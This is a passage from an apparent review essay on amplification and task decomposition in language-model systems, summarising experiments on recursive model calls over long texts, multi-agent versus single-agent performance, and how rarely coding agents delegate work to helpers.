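These systems handled texts more than ten times longer than the model could otherwise take in. On four tasks with long inputs, GPT-5 used in this way did better than several other arrangements built on it, at comparable cost. The median improvement was 26% over a method that keeps compressing what the model has read, 13% over Claude Code, and 130% over a programming agent that could also call other copies of the model. Keeping the text outside the model probably mattered a great deal, because delegation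 alone can't explain the gain over an agent that could also delegate.

Of the experiments so far, this one comes closest to a fair comparison, because the costs were similar and nobody told the model how to divide the text. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to work this way, and its results improved by a median of 28%. However, long texts suit decomposition, because a model that has to find or count things in a long document can often search each passage separately and combine the results.

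The recursion was also very shallow. By default, the copies that the main model called were ordinary models, which could not divide their passages any further. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and let the copies call copies of their own. Deeper recursion led the models to make redundant calls, which used far more text and time, and sometimes to produce output in the wrong format. Christiano's theory relies on trees with many levels, but in this experiment the second level already made things worse. Training might change that, since neither model had learned when another call is worth making.

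### One agent or several

Developers now often build systems from several agents that message one another, for practical reasons that have little to do with alignment. Comparisons of these systems with single agents are relevant to amplification if the single agent gets the same tools and can think for as long. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) counts a system as a single agent if one model makes all the decisions in one continuous loop, even if it uses tools or reviews its own work. By that standard, a model that corrects its own draft is still a single agent, so any resulting improvement isn't evidence for decomposition.

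Its survey of earlier work describes steady gains from adding agents on tasks where they don't act on a changing environment. Five agents together reached 89% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The paper's explanation is that each agent attempts the whole problem, so one agent's mistake doesn't feed into the next agent's work, and a vote removes some of the errors. The group is more reliable than one copy, but the agents have not divided the problem among themselves. According to the paper, it was still an open question whether coordination beats one strong model with tools.

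*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) argues that rules about when to add agents come from tests without a user. It reports a preregistered test of agents that work with users, and concludes that anyone proposing several agents for such work should have to show that they are better than one.

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, a study of Claude Code and Codex sessions, compares one agent with a two-level system, in which the agent passes work to helpers, when both have the same budget. It estimates that dividing the work becomes worthwhile only in sessions with at least 294 to 570 tool calls, depending on the assumptions. A typical session has a few dozen. The title suggests that division is more useful for protecting the work from errors than for getting more of it done.

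Agents in long sessions face a problem similar to the relay programmers'. When an agent runs out of room for its working text, it has to continue from a shorter version, which typically keeps about 15% of the original. Giving a separate part of the job to a helper is one way to avoid filling that space, but agents started a helper in only 563 (7.8%) of the 7,244 sessions in which they used any tool. This may partly reflect how the products are set up and what people ask of them, so it doesn't prove that more helpers would be useless. When agents did start helpers, they started just one about three-quarters of the time, and no helper in the data started another.
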